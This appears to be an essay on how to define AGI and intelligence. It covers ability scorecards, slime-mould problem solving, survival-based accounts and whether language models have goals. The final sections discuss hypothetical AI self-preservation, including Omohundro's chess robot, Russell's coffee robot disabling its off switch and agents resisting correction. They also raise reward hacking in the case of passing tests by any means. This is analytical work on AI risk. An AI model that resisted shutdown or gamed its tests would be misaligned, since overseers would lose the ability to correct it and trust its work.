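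The philosopher Edward Feser criticizes the definition in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. He argues that it is circular if "cognitive tasks" means tasks that require intelligence. He also argues that it is too broad, because an imitation could satisfy it, just as fool's gold would satisfy a definition of gold as a yellow metal. His third objection is that it lists what intelligence makes possible, such as mathematics and language, instead of giving its essence, which he takes to be the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.

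Chen and colleagues can avoid circularity by specifying the tasks, as they partly do. They also don't need to identify the essence of intelligence if they are offering an explication in Carnap's sense, which only has to serve its purpose. The objection that their definition is too broad is more serious. A chemist can tell gold from fool's gold because gold has properties besides its colour, and intelligence may likewise involve more than success at tasks. Feser believes that it does, and that models lack this further element because algorithms respond to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meaning. He compares AI to stage magic, where we know that the magician's methods can produce only an illusion, however convincing the trick.

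Feser assumes what he needs to prove when he compares AI to a magic trick. A magician who appears to saw a woman in half leaves her whole, so the trick doesn't produce the result it imitates. But a machine that simulates addition really adds, and a language model's proof is a proof if every step is valid. If understanding makes no difference to what a system can do, it is irrelevant to ranking systems or predicting what they will do. It could still matter for other questions, such as whether a model means anything by its words.

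### Ten abilities from human psychometrics

Four months before the *Nature* article, Hendrycks, Song and 31 colleagues had gone through the tasks one by one in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) and reached the opposite conclusion. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analyses. The theory has a general intelligence factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and more than eighty narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the general factor and award up to ten points for each of ten broad abilities.

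| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The framework defines AGI as a total score of 100. GPT-5 gets full marks for writing and mathematics but none for storing new memories, such as a story or a user's correction from an earlier occasion. The framework is a set of task descriptions instead of a fixed benchmark, so anyone can score a new model by hand. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which appeared in November 2026, still takes its scores from the 2025 table. Those scores cover models from 2023 and 2025, so they don't show how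 the stronger models released since would do.

The choice of abilities also matters. The same November paper notes that a standard list has sixteen broad human abilities, and that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones to measure the mind and not its sensors and motors. But they kept hearing and reaction time, so a deaf professor could score no more than 90, and Hawking would have lost points for speed. Nobody would say that either lacked general intelligence, so a score of 100 cannot be necessary for it. This supports the view of Chen and colleagues that a general intelligence may be unable to do some things.

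A total score can also hide a system's strengths and weaknesses. Suppose one system scores 100% on knowledge, writing, mathematics, reasoning and retrieval, but only 20% on the other five abilities. A second system has the opposite scores, and a third scores 55% on all ten.

| System | First five abilities | Other five abilities | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
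| Scholar | 100% | 20% | 60% | 45% | 33% |
| Observer | 20% | 100% | 60% | 45% | 33% |
| All-rounder | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

The scholar could help a mathematician and the observer could monitor a building site, but they score the same on all three averages. The all-rounder comes last by the arithmetic mean (the sum of the scores divided by ten). It comes first by the geometric mean (the tenth root of their product) and the harmonic mean (ten divided by the sum of their reciprocals), because low scores reduce these two means more.

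Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applies the three averages to GPT-5 and gets 58%, 16% and 0%, starting from a total one point higher than the one in the table above. He argues that the arithmetic mean lets strengths hide serious weaknesses, even though the weakest part often limits the whole in both people and machines. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, makes the same objection using the example of a system that scores 90% for speed and 0% for memory storage. The system gets nine points towards AGI for its speed, although it cannot retain anything new from one session to the next.

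Fourati prefers to average over the whole range from the harmonic to the arithmetic mean, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24%. He notes that this is closer to the model's results of 10 to 18% on ARC-AGI-2. But percentages on different tests have no common unit, so the agreement means little.

Fourati's 16% also depends heavily on the value he substitutes for GPT-5's zero in memory storage. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so he uses a millionth of the full score instead. With a thousandth, the geometric mean would have been about 31%. He also imagines a future model identical to GPT-5 except for a memory score of 30%. Its arithmetic mean would be only three points higher, but its geometric mean would rise to about 55%. The deaf professor, with nine perfect scores and a zero, would get about 25% with Fourati's substitute and zero without it.

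Whether one ability can make up for another depends on the work, so no single average of abilities suits every purpose. Deafness doesn't hinder a translator of written texts, but a personal assistant who forgets every instruction overnight is of limited use. David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, compares the models' lack of recall with Korsakoff's syndrome, a condition that damages memory, and does not think this rules out general intelligence.

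In the table by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and higher on seven, so any weighted average that counts any of those seven puts GPT-5 ahead. The ranking of the two models is therefore much more secure than any estimate of how close either is to AGI.

### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the assumption, common to most discussions of AGI, that AI advances along a single scale from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But they think that no way of weighting the goals and environments is correct, and conclude that intelligence varies along many dimensions and that any single scale is arbitrary. One formula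 might rate a system at 3.56, they write, while an equally plausible one could give a very different result. They also question using humans as the standard, since apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they do poorly at human tasks such as spelling.

They call a mind more familiar the more it resembles ours, in what it does or how it works. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, and AI is less familiar than either, because it shares none of our evolutionary history or bodily needs. We should therefore expect it to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that hardly any human would make.

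Their example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that recognised the original now gives a wildly wrong label. A team led by Andrew Ilyas found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. Critics had taken the errors as proof that the programs had not learned what the objects were. Optical illusions likewise fool nearly everyone, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

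Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that one bizarre failure, such as a model rating 9.11 as larger than 9.9, cannot refute a claim of general intelligence, and that one brilliant result, such as a high IQ score, cannot establish it. IQ scores may correlate with wider abilities in humans, but they need not do so in machines.

This is good advice about single results. A single failure is still evidence about similar tasks, and a firm whose model confuses decimals should not let it check invoices. Failures across many kinds of task would also count against generality, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow in referring to "a broad enough range" of goals. Their argument undermines the *Nature* article's title more than its evidence. The evidence covers many fields, so it does not rest on one brilliant result, but AI cannot have reached a human level of intelligence if there is no single scale to measure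 it on.

### Facts, words or values

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement. He then applies them to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. That claim resembles the argument in *Nature* but is cruder. His evidence is from 2024 and 2025.

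| What the definition counts | Example | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | The popular idea of beating most people at most tasks | Yes |
| Position on a scale of depth and breadth | Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" | No |
| Profile of mental abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues | No |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | Chollet | No |
| Replacement of human workers | OpenAI's charter | Undecided without evidence from the labour market |
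| Nothing, because the term is too empty to measure | Sceptics about the word | Refuses to answer |

He chose and applied the definitions alone, and he says that others still need to test his method. Even so, the pattern shows that people can reach different verdicts on the same models without being wrong about what the models can do.

If two sides would agree once they had a complete list of what a system can and cannot do, they are arguing about facts. Chen and colleagues could accept every score that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, including the zero for memory, and still call it generally intelligent, because they don't require a system to do everything. That part of the dispute is about words. The list wouldn't change Feser's mind either, but he also has a belief about what goes on inside the machine.

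Other critics do disagree about the facts. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because building it would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. If so, machines should remain unable to do some things humans can, regardless of the labels used. The essay adds that recent audits have undermined the evidence from benchmarks. A flawed benchmark weakens the evidence that a machine has an ability, but it doesn't show that the machine lacks it.

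Deciding which abilities count as intelligence involves value judgments. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) call intelligence a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. They examine the choices behind competing definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which leaves out unpaid work. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test in which an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. Steve Wozniak of Apple suggested that a machine should walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee. A system could pass either test and fail the other, and no experiment could show which test matters more.

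Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conclude that every conception of AGI must reflect such priorities. This is convincing as a claim about choosing the tasks, but once someone has chosen them, whether a machine can make the coffee is a question of fact that people with very different values can check.

The choice of definition has practical consequences when money or law depends on it. Aguilera Briones points to contracts and regulations that take effect when AGI arrives. He wants anyone who adopts a definition for these uses to ask who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result and who may change the rule later. He acknowledges that an author with a stake in the verdict can still write a good definition. But if a company chooses the tasks, runs the tests and announces the result, its claim is very hard for anyone else to check. A contract that named the tasks and an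 independent examiner would avoid much of this difficulty, and would not need the word "intelligence".

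## Living things and intelligence as a means of staying alive

Whoever sets a test for a machine decides what counts as success, whether the test uses Legg and Hutter's rewards, Chollet's games or a list of abilities that defines AGI. None of these tests explains why a system would want to succeed. Some biologists and philosophers start with that question. They think intelligence is primarily a means of staying alive, and doubt that the concept makes sense for a system that has nothing to lose.

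In *Self-Concern Across Scales*, Sims (2022) imagines a robot that recognises threatening dogs 99% of the time but never gets out of their way. The robot seems to lack something basic, even though it does its task almost perfectly.

The argument behind the example has four steps. A living thing must keep itself going or fall apart. Some things around it, such as food and poison, therefore matter to it. Because they matter, it has a basis for telling what is relevant from what it can ignore. Nothing can act intelligently without making that distinction, since every situation contains far more facts than anyone can consider. If the argument is sound, intelligence depends on having a life to preserve, or something very like one.

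### From the homeostat to the living cell

Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps conditions such as its temperature and blood sugar within the limits it needs. In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built an electrical machine, the homeostat, that did something similar. It had four connected units, each with a magnetic needle whose position changed the current flowing to the others. Whenever a needle swung too far from the centre, a switch in that unit changed its electrical settings at random until the needle stayed within bounds. Each switch had 25 positions, so there were 390,625 possible combinations. Ashby could reverse a connection or tie two needles together, and the homeostat would go through new combinations until one kept the needles steady.

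The homeostat adapted to changes that nobody had programmed it to handle, which sounds like a modest kind of intelligence, but nothing happened to the machine if a needle stayed out of bounds. Ashby had chosen the limits, and they mattered only to him. Sims takes from Ashby the idea of a system that returns to a set range after a disturbance, and adds that the system must depend on staying in that range to keep functioning. He uses the term "self-concern" for a system's tendency to bring about the states its continued functioning depends on. Self-concern doesn't require self-awareness, so a bacterium can have it.

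In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described the kind of system that meets this condition. They called it autopoietic, from the Greek for self-making, because it continually produces its own parts. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, explains this with a living cell. The cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition. The membrane, which is made of those proteins and fats, maintains that composition by controlling what enters and leaves. If one of these processes stops, the others soon stop too. A car factory, by contrast, makes cars rather than its own parts, so people have to build and repair it.

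Computer programs do not have to keep themselves going. Jaeger points out that anyone can store a program, erase it and load it again without affecting how well it runs, whereas a cell has to spend energy just to keep existing. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, make the same point about phones. A phone can beep more urgently as its battery runs down, but if nobody charges it tonight, it will work just as well when someone plugs it in tomorrow.

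### From stakes to relevance

Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, takes this contrast furthest: "Biologically, intelligence is the ability to survive." By this definition, every living thing is intelligent because it has survived so far. Reflexes and instincts count as much as reasoning, as long as they serve the organism. Bruiger considers a machine that does not maintain itself a tool, and attributes its intelligence to the people who design or use it.

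Jaeger argues that tools cannot become generally intelligent. He borrows the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as chess, every problem has a definite starting point and goal, and a finite set of possible moves. In a large world, information is scarce, ambiguous or misleading, and most problems are still undefined. For example, someone who comes home to a house full of smoke has no list of options and must first work out whether the problem is the fire, a sleeping child or a door that will not open.

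Jaeger argues that no algorithm can take this first step. Before a program can search for the relevant facts, it must determine where to search. That requires another search, which also depends on what is relevant, and so on without end. He thinks organisms escape this regress because they are trying to stay alive, and even a bacterium can distinguish food from poison. Algorithms never face the problem, he argues, because programmers and training data have already defined everything in their world.

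The bacterium is a weak example of working out what is relevant, because it inherits its receptors for certain chemicals. Natural selection favored bacteria that had those receptors, much as training adjusts a neural network until it responds to some features of its input and ignores others. Jaeger answers that a cell makes its own receptors, while people supply a program with its sensors and goals. This is a real difference in how the two systems come about, but it does not determine how well either picks out what matters.

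Jaeger's definition also partly settles in advance whether algorithms can have general intelligence. One of the seven abilities it requires is setting one's own goals, which he thinks algorithms cannot do. Someone who judges intelligence by success at tasks has no reason to accept that requirement. Another required ability, coping with ill-defined situations, is easier to test. GPT-6 Astra coped well with the unexplained games of ARC-AGI-3. Jaeger could fairly reply that such games are still a small world, but that would leave open how well algorithms cope with larger ones.

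The four-step argument has gaps. Something can matter to an organism that cannot detect it. Carbon monoxide, for example, can kill people even though they cannot smell it. More importantly, the conclusion requires a stake in survival to be the only source of relevance, but the steps show at most that it is one source.

### Slime moulds in a maze and on a map of Japan

The best-known experiments on problem solving without a brain used *Physarum polycephalum*, a yellow slime mould that lives on the forest floor. In its feeding stage it is a single cell with many nuclei and can cover tens of square centimetres, according to *Model organism as boundary object*. The cell forms a network of tubes whose walls contract about every two minutes. The contractions push fluid back and forth, carrying nutrients and chemical signals throughout the cell.

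In 2000, Nakagaki and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the slime mould can find the shortest way through a maze. The BBC reported at the time that the maze measured about 30 square centimetres and had four possible routes. *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (2001), a follow-up paper, describes how the slime mould first filled the whole maze like a sheet. After the researchers put food at two points, the parts in dead ends shrank until a single tube connected the food by the shortest route.

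The slime mould already filled every corridor of the maze and only had to withdraw from the longer ones, whereas a mouse sees one corridor at a time and has to search. A very simple mechanism could achieve this. Suppose two tubes connect the food, one twice as long as the other, and that tubes widen when they carry a lot of fluid and narrow when they carry little. At first the tubes are equally wide, and the short one carries two-thirds of the flow because fluid passes through it more easily. If each tube's capacity then adjusts to the flow it has just carried, the short tube carries four-fifths in the next round, eight-ninths in the one after, and 99.9% by the tenth. The long tube withers away without any part of the organism comparing the two lengths.

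Ten years later, Tero and colleagues set the slime mould a harder task in *Rules for biologically inspired adaptive network design* (2010). They placed it where Tokyo would be on a map and put oat flakes in the positions of 36 surrounding cities, as Scientific American's *Slime mold validates efficiency of Tokyo rail network* describes. The mould connected the flakes with a network that looked rather like the region's railways, and the resemblance grew when the team added barriers to represent the terrain.

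The cheapest such network has only one route between any two cities, so one broken link cuts it in two. Extra links make it more reliable and shorten some journeys, but they add to its length and cost. Tero and colleagues found that the slime mould's networks were comparable to the railways in total length, efficiency and fault tolerance. They also built a mathematical model of the main mechanism that forms these networks.

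Researchers disagreed from the start about what such results show. Nakagaki's team thought the maze result revealed a primitive intelligence, according to the BBC, while the slime mould experts in NPR's *slime mould smarts* (2000) considered it far from remarkable. *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* claims that some microorganisms can solve problems as well as humans, or even better. This goes too far, because the slime mould did well at one kind of task, whereas the railway's engineers also had to deal with land prices, timetables and existing lines.

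Reid (2023), in *Thoughts from the forest floor*, makes a broader case by reviewing evidence of memory, learning and decision-making in the slime mould. For example, the slime mould leaves a trail as it crawls and uses it as a record of where it has been, which helps it escape from a U-shaped trap with food on the far side. It also avoids light, and when researchers unevenly lit the area between two food sources, its tubes no longer took the shortest path. These results fit the survival argument well, since food and harmful light both matter to the organism and affect what it does.

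But Nakagaki and Yamada suggest in *Morphogenesis of tube network in true slime mold* that a non-living chemical mixture in which waves of reaction spread may also be able to navigate a maze. The mathematical model of the Tokyo network is not alive either. So finding a short path does not seem to require a stake in survival.

Saying that the slime mould found the path because it is intelligent also explains little. The flow through its tubes is a better explanation. Knowing the mechanism does not rule out intelligence, in slime moulds or in language models, but a mechanism suited to network problems gives little reason to expect success at other kinds of problem. Jaeger credits every cell with goals but denies that single cells have cognition, while Reid describes the slime mould's abilities as cognitive. They could agree on everything the organism does and still disagree about whether to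 call it cognition.

### Surviving without much intelligence

By Bruiger's definition, a bacterium, an oak and a physicist are all intelligent because they are all alive. The definition could rank them only by how long their kind has lasted, which would put the bacterium far ahead. Bruiger explains that many organisms get by with little flexibility because natural selection favours automatic behaviour in stable conditions. Such behaviour is reliable and efficient, while a more general intelligence needs a lot of resource-intensive brain tissue. Every species is intelligent enough for its niche, and many niches require very little intelligence.

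Survival also depends on the surroundings. The dodo did well on Mauritius until sailors arrived with rats and pigs. It died out within about a century, though the birds had not become any less intelligent. And intelligent people don't always put survival first. A doctor who treats patients in an epidemic knows that she is risking her life, but people don't consider her unintelligent for doing it.

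Sims avoids these objections by claiming less. He regards intelligence as fundamentally a strategy for coping with a complicated environment, but he does not limit it to problems of survival. This is a plausible account of where intelligence came from, but it does not imply that every intelligent system must still have survival as its main task. Similarly, feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them flew, but an engineer can explain how a wing works without mentioning warmth.

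### Whether the stakes can be artificial

Sims thinks a machine may need processes that work like those of living things, though he does not require it to be alive, to reproduce or to grow old. He names three features that organisms need for self-concern, but he does not consider them sufficient. An organism takes in energy and controls its use. Its body provides information about the outside world and its own condition at the same time, as skin does. Its parts, down to the small ones, share a fate, so damage to the whole threatens each of them.

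Most computers do not act to keep themselves running. Beaulieu and Kriegman imagine someone who gives a computer electricity only when it does something useful. The computer would learn nothing, because its makers did not build it to act to get electricity. Being fragile is not enough to produce such behavior, since whirlpools and soufflés also collapse.

They also describe a device for which energy did make a difference. The British cyberneticist Gordon Pask grew metal circuits in a chemical solution, where they competed for the current they needed to grow and persist. He supplied current only where a circuit's output showed some sensitivity to sound. The circuits became steadily better at detecting sound, although Pask had not designed any of their parts to do so.

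Pask's circuits count against the view that only living things can have something at stake. Their existence depended on what they could detect, and they developed the ability to detect what they needed to. One objection is that the goal was Pask's, since he decided what they had to do to keep growing. But rabbits did not choose to fear foxes either; they fear them because bolder rabbits left fewer young. If that fear counts as the rabbit's own even though it came from natural selection, a machine's goals could also be its own even though they came from design or training.

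A system may not need stakes of its own to tell what is relevant. A vet can judge which symptoms threaten a horse, although her own life is not in danger. Bruiger objects that learning about the preferences of others is not the same as having them, which is true, but learning about them is enough for a correct diagnosis. A defender of the survival argument could say that the vet understands need only because she has needs herself. A system without needs would refute this claim about how minds develop if it judged relevance well in unfamiliar situations. Language models have learned from text in which people wrote down what mattered to them, so they are an obvious test case, whether or not training has also given them something like drives.

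### The Survival Game

Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, base a measure of intelligence on survival. They picture the members of a species queuing outside a room and going in one by one to answer a question. Those who get it wrong vanish, and the species passes if anyone gets it right. A machine's score is the number of failures, X, before it finds the right answer. They treat a lower average and variance of X over many problems as higher intelligence.

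Counting failures before success can distinguish between systems that have the same accuracy. Suppose two systems both solve 90% of problems at the first attempt. On each of the remaining problems, one fails once before succeeding and the other fails 1,000 times. The first averages 0.1 failures per problem and the second averages 100.

Zhan and colleagues sort systems into levels by how fast the probability of X failures falls as X grows. They compare that probability with 1/X^α, which falls faster when α is larger.

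| Level | α | Average number of failures | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 2 or less | Infinite | Infinite |
| Capable | More than 2, up to 3 | Finite | Infinite |
| Autonomous | More than 3 | Finite | Finite |

An average can be infinite because long runs of failures, though rare, add too much to it. When α is 2, each value of X adds X times its probability, which is proportional to 1/X², so it adds an amount proportional to 1/X. Adding up 1/X from 10 to 100 gives about 2.3, and each further factor of ten adds about 2.3 more, so the total grows without limit.

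No real task has infinitely many possible answers. Zhan and colleagues treat the number of failures as infinite when it approaches the number of attempts needed to try every possibility, because trying them all would be impractical. This is reasonable for a monkey trying to type Shakespeare's works at random, but less so for their first task, recognising handwritten digits, where a machine can fail at most nine times before it reaches the right digit.

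On the digits, a simple linear program was at the Limited level, a basic neural network was at the Capable level, and a network designed for images was close to the Autonomous level. Systems for harder image tasks, web search and recommending products were at the Limited level. Language models of up to about 72 billion parameters were also at the Limited level on most tasks, although the largest came near the Capable level in programming.

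These results depend heavily on how Zhan and colleagues counted failures. Each system gave every possible answer a score, rather than trying, failing and trying again, and they counted every answer that scored higher than a reference answer as a failure. For text, they repeated this for each successive word of something a person had written. A model that scored "big" above the writer's "large" therefore failed, even if both words were fine. The method still assigns the right level if the number of failures before any good answer is proportional to the number before the reference answer, but they acknowledge that they have not verified this. The models also had no chance to learn from a failure, which is much of what makes trial and error useful to an animal.

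The mathematics results look like a product of this method. The models did worse on primary-school problems than on competition problems, and Zhan and colleagues conclude that the models can hardly add or subtract. But on the primary-school problems a model had to give the final number straight after the question, whereas on the competition problems it had to predict the next word of a written solution, given all the earlier steps.

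Larger models had a higher α, so Zhan and colleagues also extended the trend until α reached 3. They estimate that a model would need 10^18 parameters to reach the Autonomous level in mathematics, law and programming, and 10^26 for general text. Loading the larger model would require chips worth 40 million times as much as Apple, and it would take 70 years of hardware progress to make this feasible. The trend comes from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a factor of 144, and the projection for general text extends it by a further factor of more than 10^15. The target for general text may be out of reach at any size, because nobody can predict exactly which words a stranger will choose. The estimate for mathematics is doubtful too, because the language models that have since won olympiad medals must be far smaller. A model with 10^18 parameters would fill some 50 million of the chips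 in their calculation.

The Survival Game is useful for ranking systems on tasks where repeated mistakes have serious consequences. Despite its name, it does not test whether intelligence depends on survival. A model loses nothing when it fails, and its score would be the same if it did lose something.

### Learning agents that can die

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) proposes artificial agents that can be damaged and can die. The agents would use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a signal such as a reward. In most reinforcement learning research, the simulated world cannot damage the agent's sensors, limbs or program, and "death" only restarts the simulation. In the proposed design, the world could damage all three, and the agent could enter a terminal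 state, where no action makes any difference and nobody resets it.

They call the ability to avoid terminal states integrity. They argue that to keep its integrity for a long time, an agent should seek empowerment, which is roughly the range of future states it can bring about by its own actions. In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach within a given time. A robot that can move to any of four squares has an empowerment of 2 bits, and one that can only go forwards or backwards has 1 bit. A robot with a dead battery has 0, because every command leads to the same result. A robot that looks far enough ahead and tries to keep its empowerment high will therefore keep its battery charged, even if nobody has told it to survive.

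Christov-Moore and colleagues expect mortal agents to cope better with new situations, because they would need a good model of the world and of their own condition. They also expect such agents to come to care for others, because cooperation would give the agents themselves more options.

The team does not report having built such an agent. They define its parts and suggest ways to simulate it, such as giving it sensors that wear out and motors that weaken as energy runs low. Their evidence comes from simpler simulations. In one set, agents that used the state of a simulated body to choose between strategies did better than standard designs, and their lead grew in more complex environments. In another, agents tried to keep as many future paths open as possible. They had no explicit reward for surviving, but they went straight to food when their energy was low and explored freely when it was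 not.

These simulations show that researchers can design something that works like hunger and can guide behaviour well. They do not rule out that an agent without it could learn to behave as well. A fairer test would give two agents the same training, make only one mortal, and compare them on tasks that neither had seen.

The evidence about care partly contradicts the prediction. In one experiment, two agents each had to keep their own bodies in balance to survive. An agent that could observe its partner's condition helped only when the researchers also made that condition part of the agent's own drive. In another, an agent gave up some of its freedom of action to let a "pet" move around more, but the researchers had included the pet's states among those the agent represented. Vulnerability alone did not make the first agent caring, and the behavior in both experiments depended largely on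 the designers' choices.

Christov-Moore and colleagues admit that an agent with a drive to persist might resist people who try to shut it down or correct it. They suggest that a vulnerable agent may be easier to correct because it shares our priorities, and that a powerful system with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. They offer no experiments to support either suggestion. But people share the same vulnerabilities and still fight each other over food and land. Bruiger expects artificial agents to put their own interests first too, and advises engineers to build tools that stay under human control. If a tool can learn to judge what is relevant, engineers would have little reason to give it a stake in its own survival.

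## Whether language models have drives, or need them

A drive, such as hunger, is a standing internal tendency to seek or avoid certain states. An instrumental goal is something a person or machine seeks because it helps with another goal, as when a student who dislikes Latin learns it to become a priest. People arguing about AI often confuse the two. They also mix up three claims: that nothing is intelligent without goals, that intelligence produces drives, and that intelligence and motivation are independent. Each claim has able defenders, but they often mean different things by "intelligence".

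### Whether intelligence requires a goal

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that having a goal is "the essence of intelligence" (*Richard Sutton*, September 2025). He likes McCarthy's definition, which refers to achieving goals, and calls anything without goals just "a behaving system".

Sutton thinks language models lack goals. They are trained to predict the next word of an existing text, and he does not count this as a goal because the prediction has no effect on which word comes next. Without a goal, he argues, no answer is better than any other, and there is no way to check during a conversation whether the model's answer was right, whereas a chess program can learn from whether its moves lead to wins.

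Patel replied that a model good enough to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad does seem to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton partly agreed, saying that models can have the goal of finding a proof and that their training in some way gives it to them. But he considers mathematics a special case, because a system can calculate the consequences of its assumptions there, whereas it has to learn about the physical world from experience.

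This concession covers more than mathematics, because laboratories also use rewards to train models to write programs and use tools. A programming agent runs its code, reads the error message and tries another fix. Its output therefore affects what it sees next, a feature Sutton found missing in next-word prediction. He could still object that the agent learns nothing lasting, because the model's parameters stay the same while it works, but that objection is about learning rather than goals.

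Training on tasks can therefore give a model goals, but we cannot tell from the reward alone which goals it has learned. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet someone who eats cake is not trying to have children. Similarly, a model rewarded whenever its programs passed a set of tests might aim to write correct programs or to pass tests by any means. Its trainers would see no difference until they gave it a test that an incorrect program could pass.

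Sutton calls the reward arbitrary, so the goal need not be survival. His examples are winning for chess and collecting nuts for a squirrel. Bruiger requires much more, and considers a machine a tool unless it maintains itself. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. His estimate seems to treat intelligence as a list of abilities, some of which the models have, rather than as an essence they lack.

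### From a lasting goal to self-preservation

The best-known argument that intelligence produces drives comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). By drives he means tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a 2008 talk, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained the drive to self-protection with a chess-playing robot:

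1. The robot chooses whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal, which is to play and win chess.
2. If someone switches it off, it will play no more chess.
3. By its own standard, being switched off is therefore a very bad outcome.
4. If it can foresee this outcome and prevent it, it will.

Nobody has to program the robot to fear death. Omohundro derives other drives in the same way. The robot will protect its goal from changes, because it would win fewer chess games if someone converted it to playing draughts. It will also try to get more computing power and energy, because they would help it play better. He expects it to behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" unless its designers take great care.

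The philosopher Nick Bostrom states the condition more exactly in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). If an agent's final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake, extends some way into the future, the agent can often make success more likely by surviving to act later. It therefore has a reason to survive, even if its designers gave its survival no value in itself. Bostrom calls the general pattern instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same few useful things, including survival, resources and better technology.

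Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading for instrumental goals. People file their tax returns to keep out of trouble, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it. The difference affects predictions, because hunger for sugar persists in people who already eat too much of it, whereas an instrumental goal should disappear once it no longer helps. Bostrom also notes that software agents can copy themselves exactly, so they might care little about the survival of any particular copy.

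Neither argument derives self-preservation from intelligence alone. Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that is trying to accomplish a goal, so he assumes the goal. Bostrom defines intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. This skill makes an agent more likely to notice that staying switched on would be useful, but whether it is useful depends on the agent's goal. A program whose only aim is to find the best move in one chess position has no reason to stay on until tomorrow. Even a goal in the future doesn't always favour survival. A homing missile has to stay intact until it reaches its target, but it achieves its goal by exploding.

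The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose it has a 90% chance of success if nobody interferes, and there is a 1% chance that someone switches it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is 0.99 × 0.9, or 89.1%. Disabling the switch raises this to 90%, so a robot rewarded only for coffee will disable it. But if disabling the switch carries a 2% risk of breaking the robot, doing so lowers its chance to 88.2%, and it should leave the switch alone. The designers could also give it as much reward for being switched off as it could expect from fetching the coffee, so that it would gain nothing by disabling the switch.

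LeCun replied to Russell that the robot's motive for staying switched on disappears once the coffee has arrived. He also thinks people would have to be remarkably stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. Russell answers that companies already give powerful systems the wrong objectives, such as maximising clicks on social media. In his replies, LeCun accepts that some goals would lead a machine to protect itself, but disputes whether anyone will build a dangerous machine with such a goal, which depends more on engineers and companies than on what intelligence is.

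The argument also applies to some uses of language models more than others. A model that answers a single question may have no aim beyond the reply. An agent told to run a shop profitably for a year has a goal that it cannot achieve if someone deletes it before the year ends, provided it plans towards that goal instead of just producing the next plausible step.

### Whether intelligence and motivation are independent

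Bostrom also defends independence in his orthogonality thesis, which holds that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A machine far more intelligent than any human could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows for some exceptions, since a very simple system could not hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

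One argument for the thesis comes from David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, nothing the sand-counting machine learned would give it a new final goal. Bostrom thinks the thesis holds even if Hume was wrong, because a strong enough desire to count sand could outweigh any beliefs that motivate action. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis and cites Hutter's imaginary AIXI as an example of a highly intelligent agent that could have essentially any goal.

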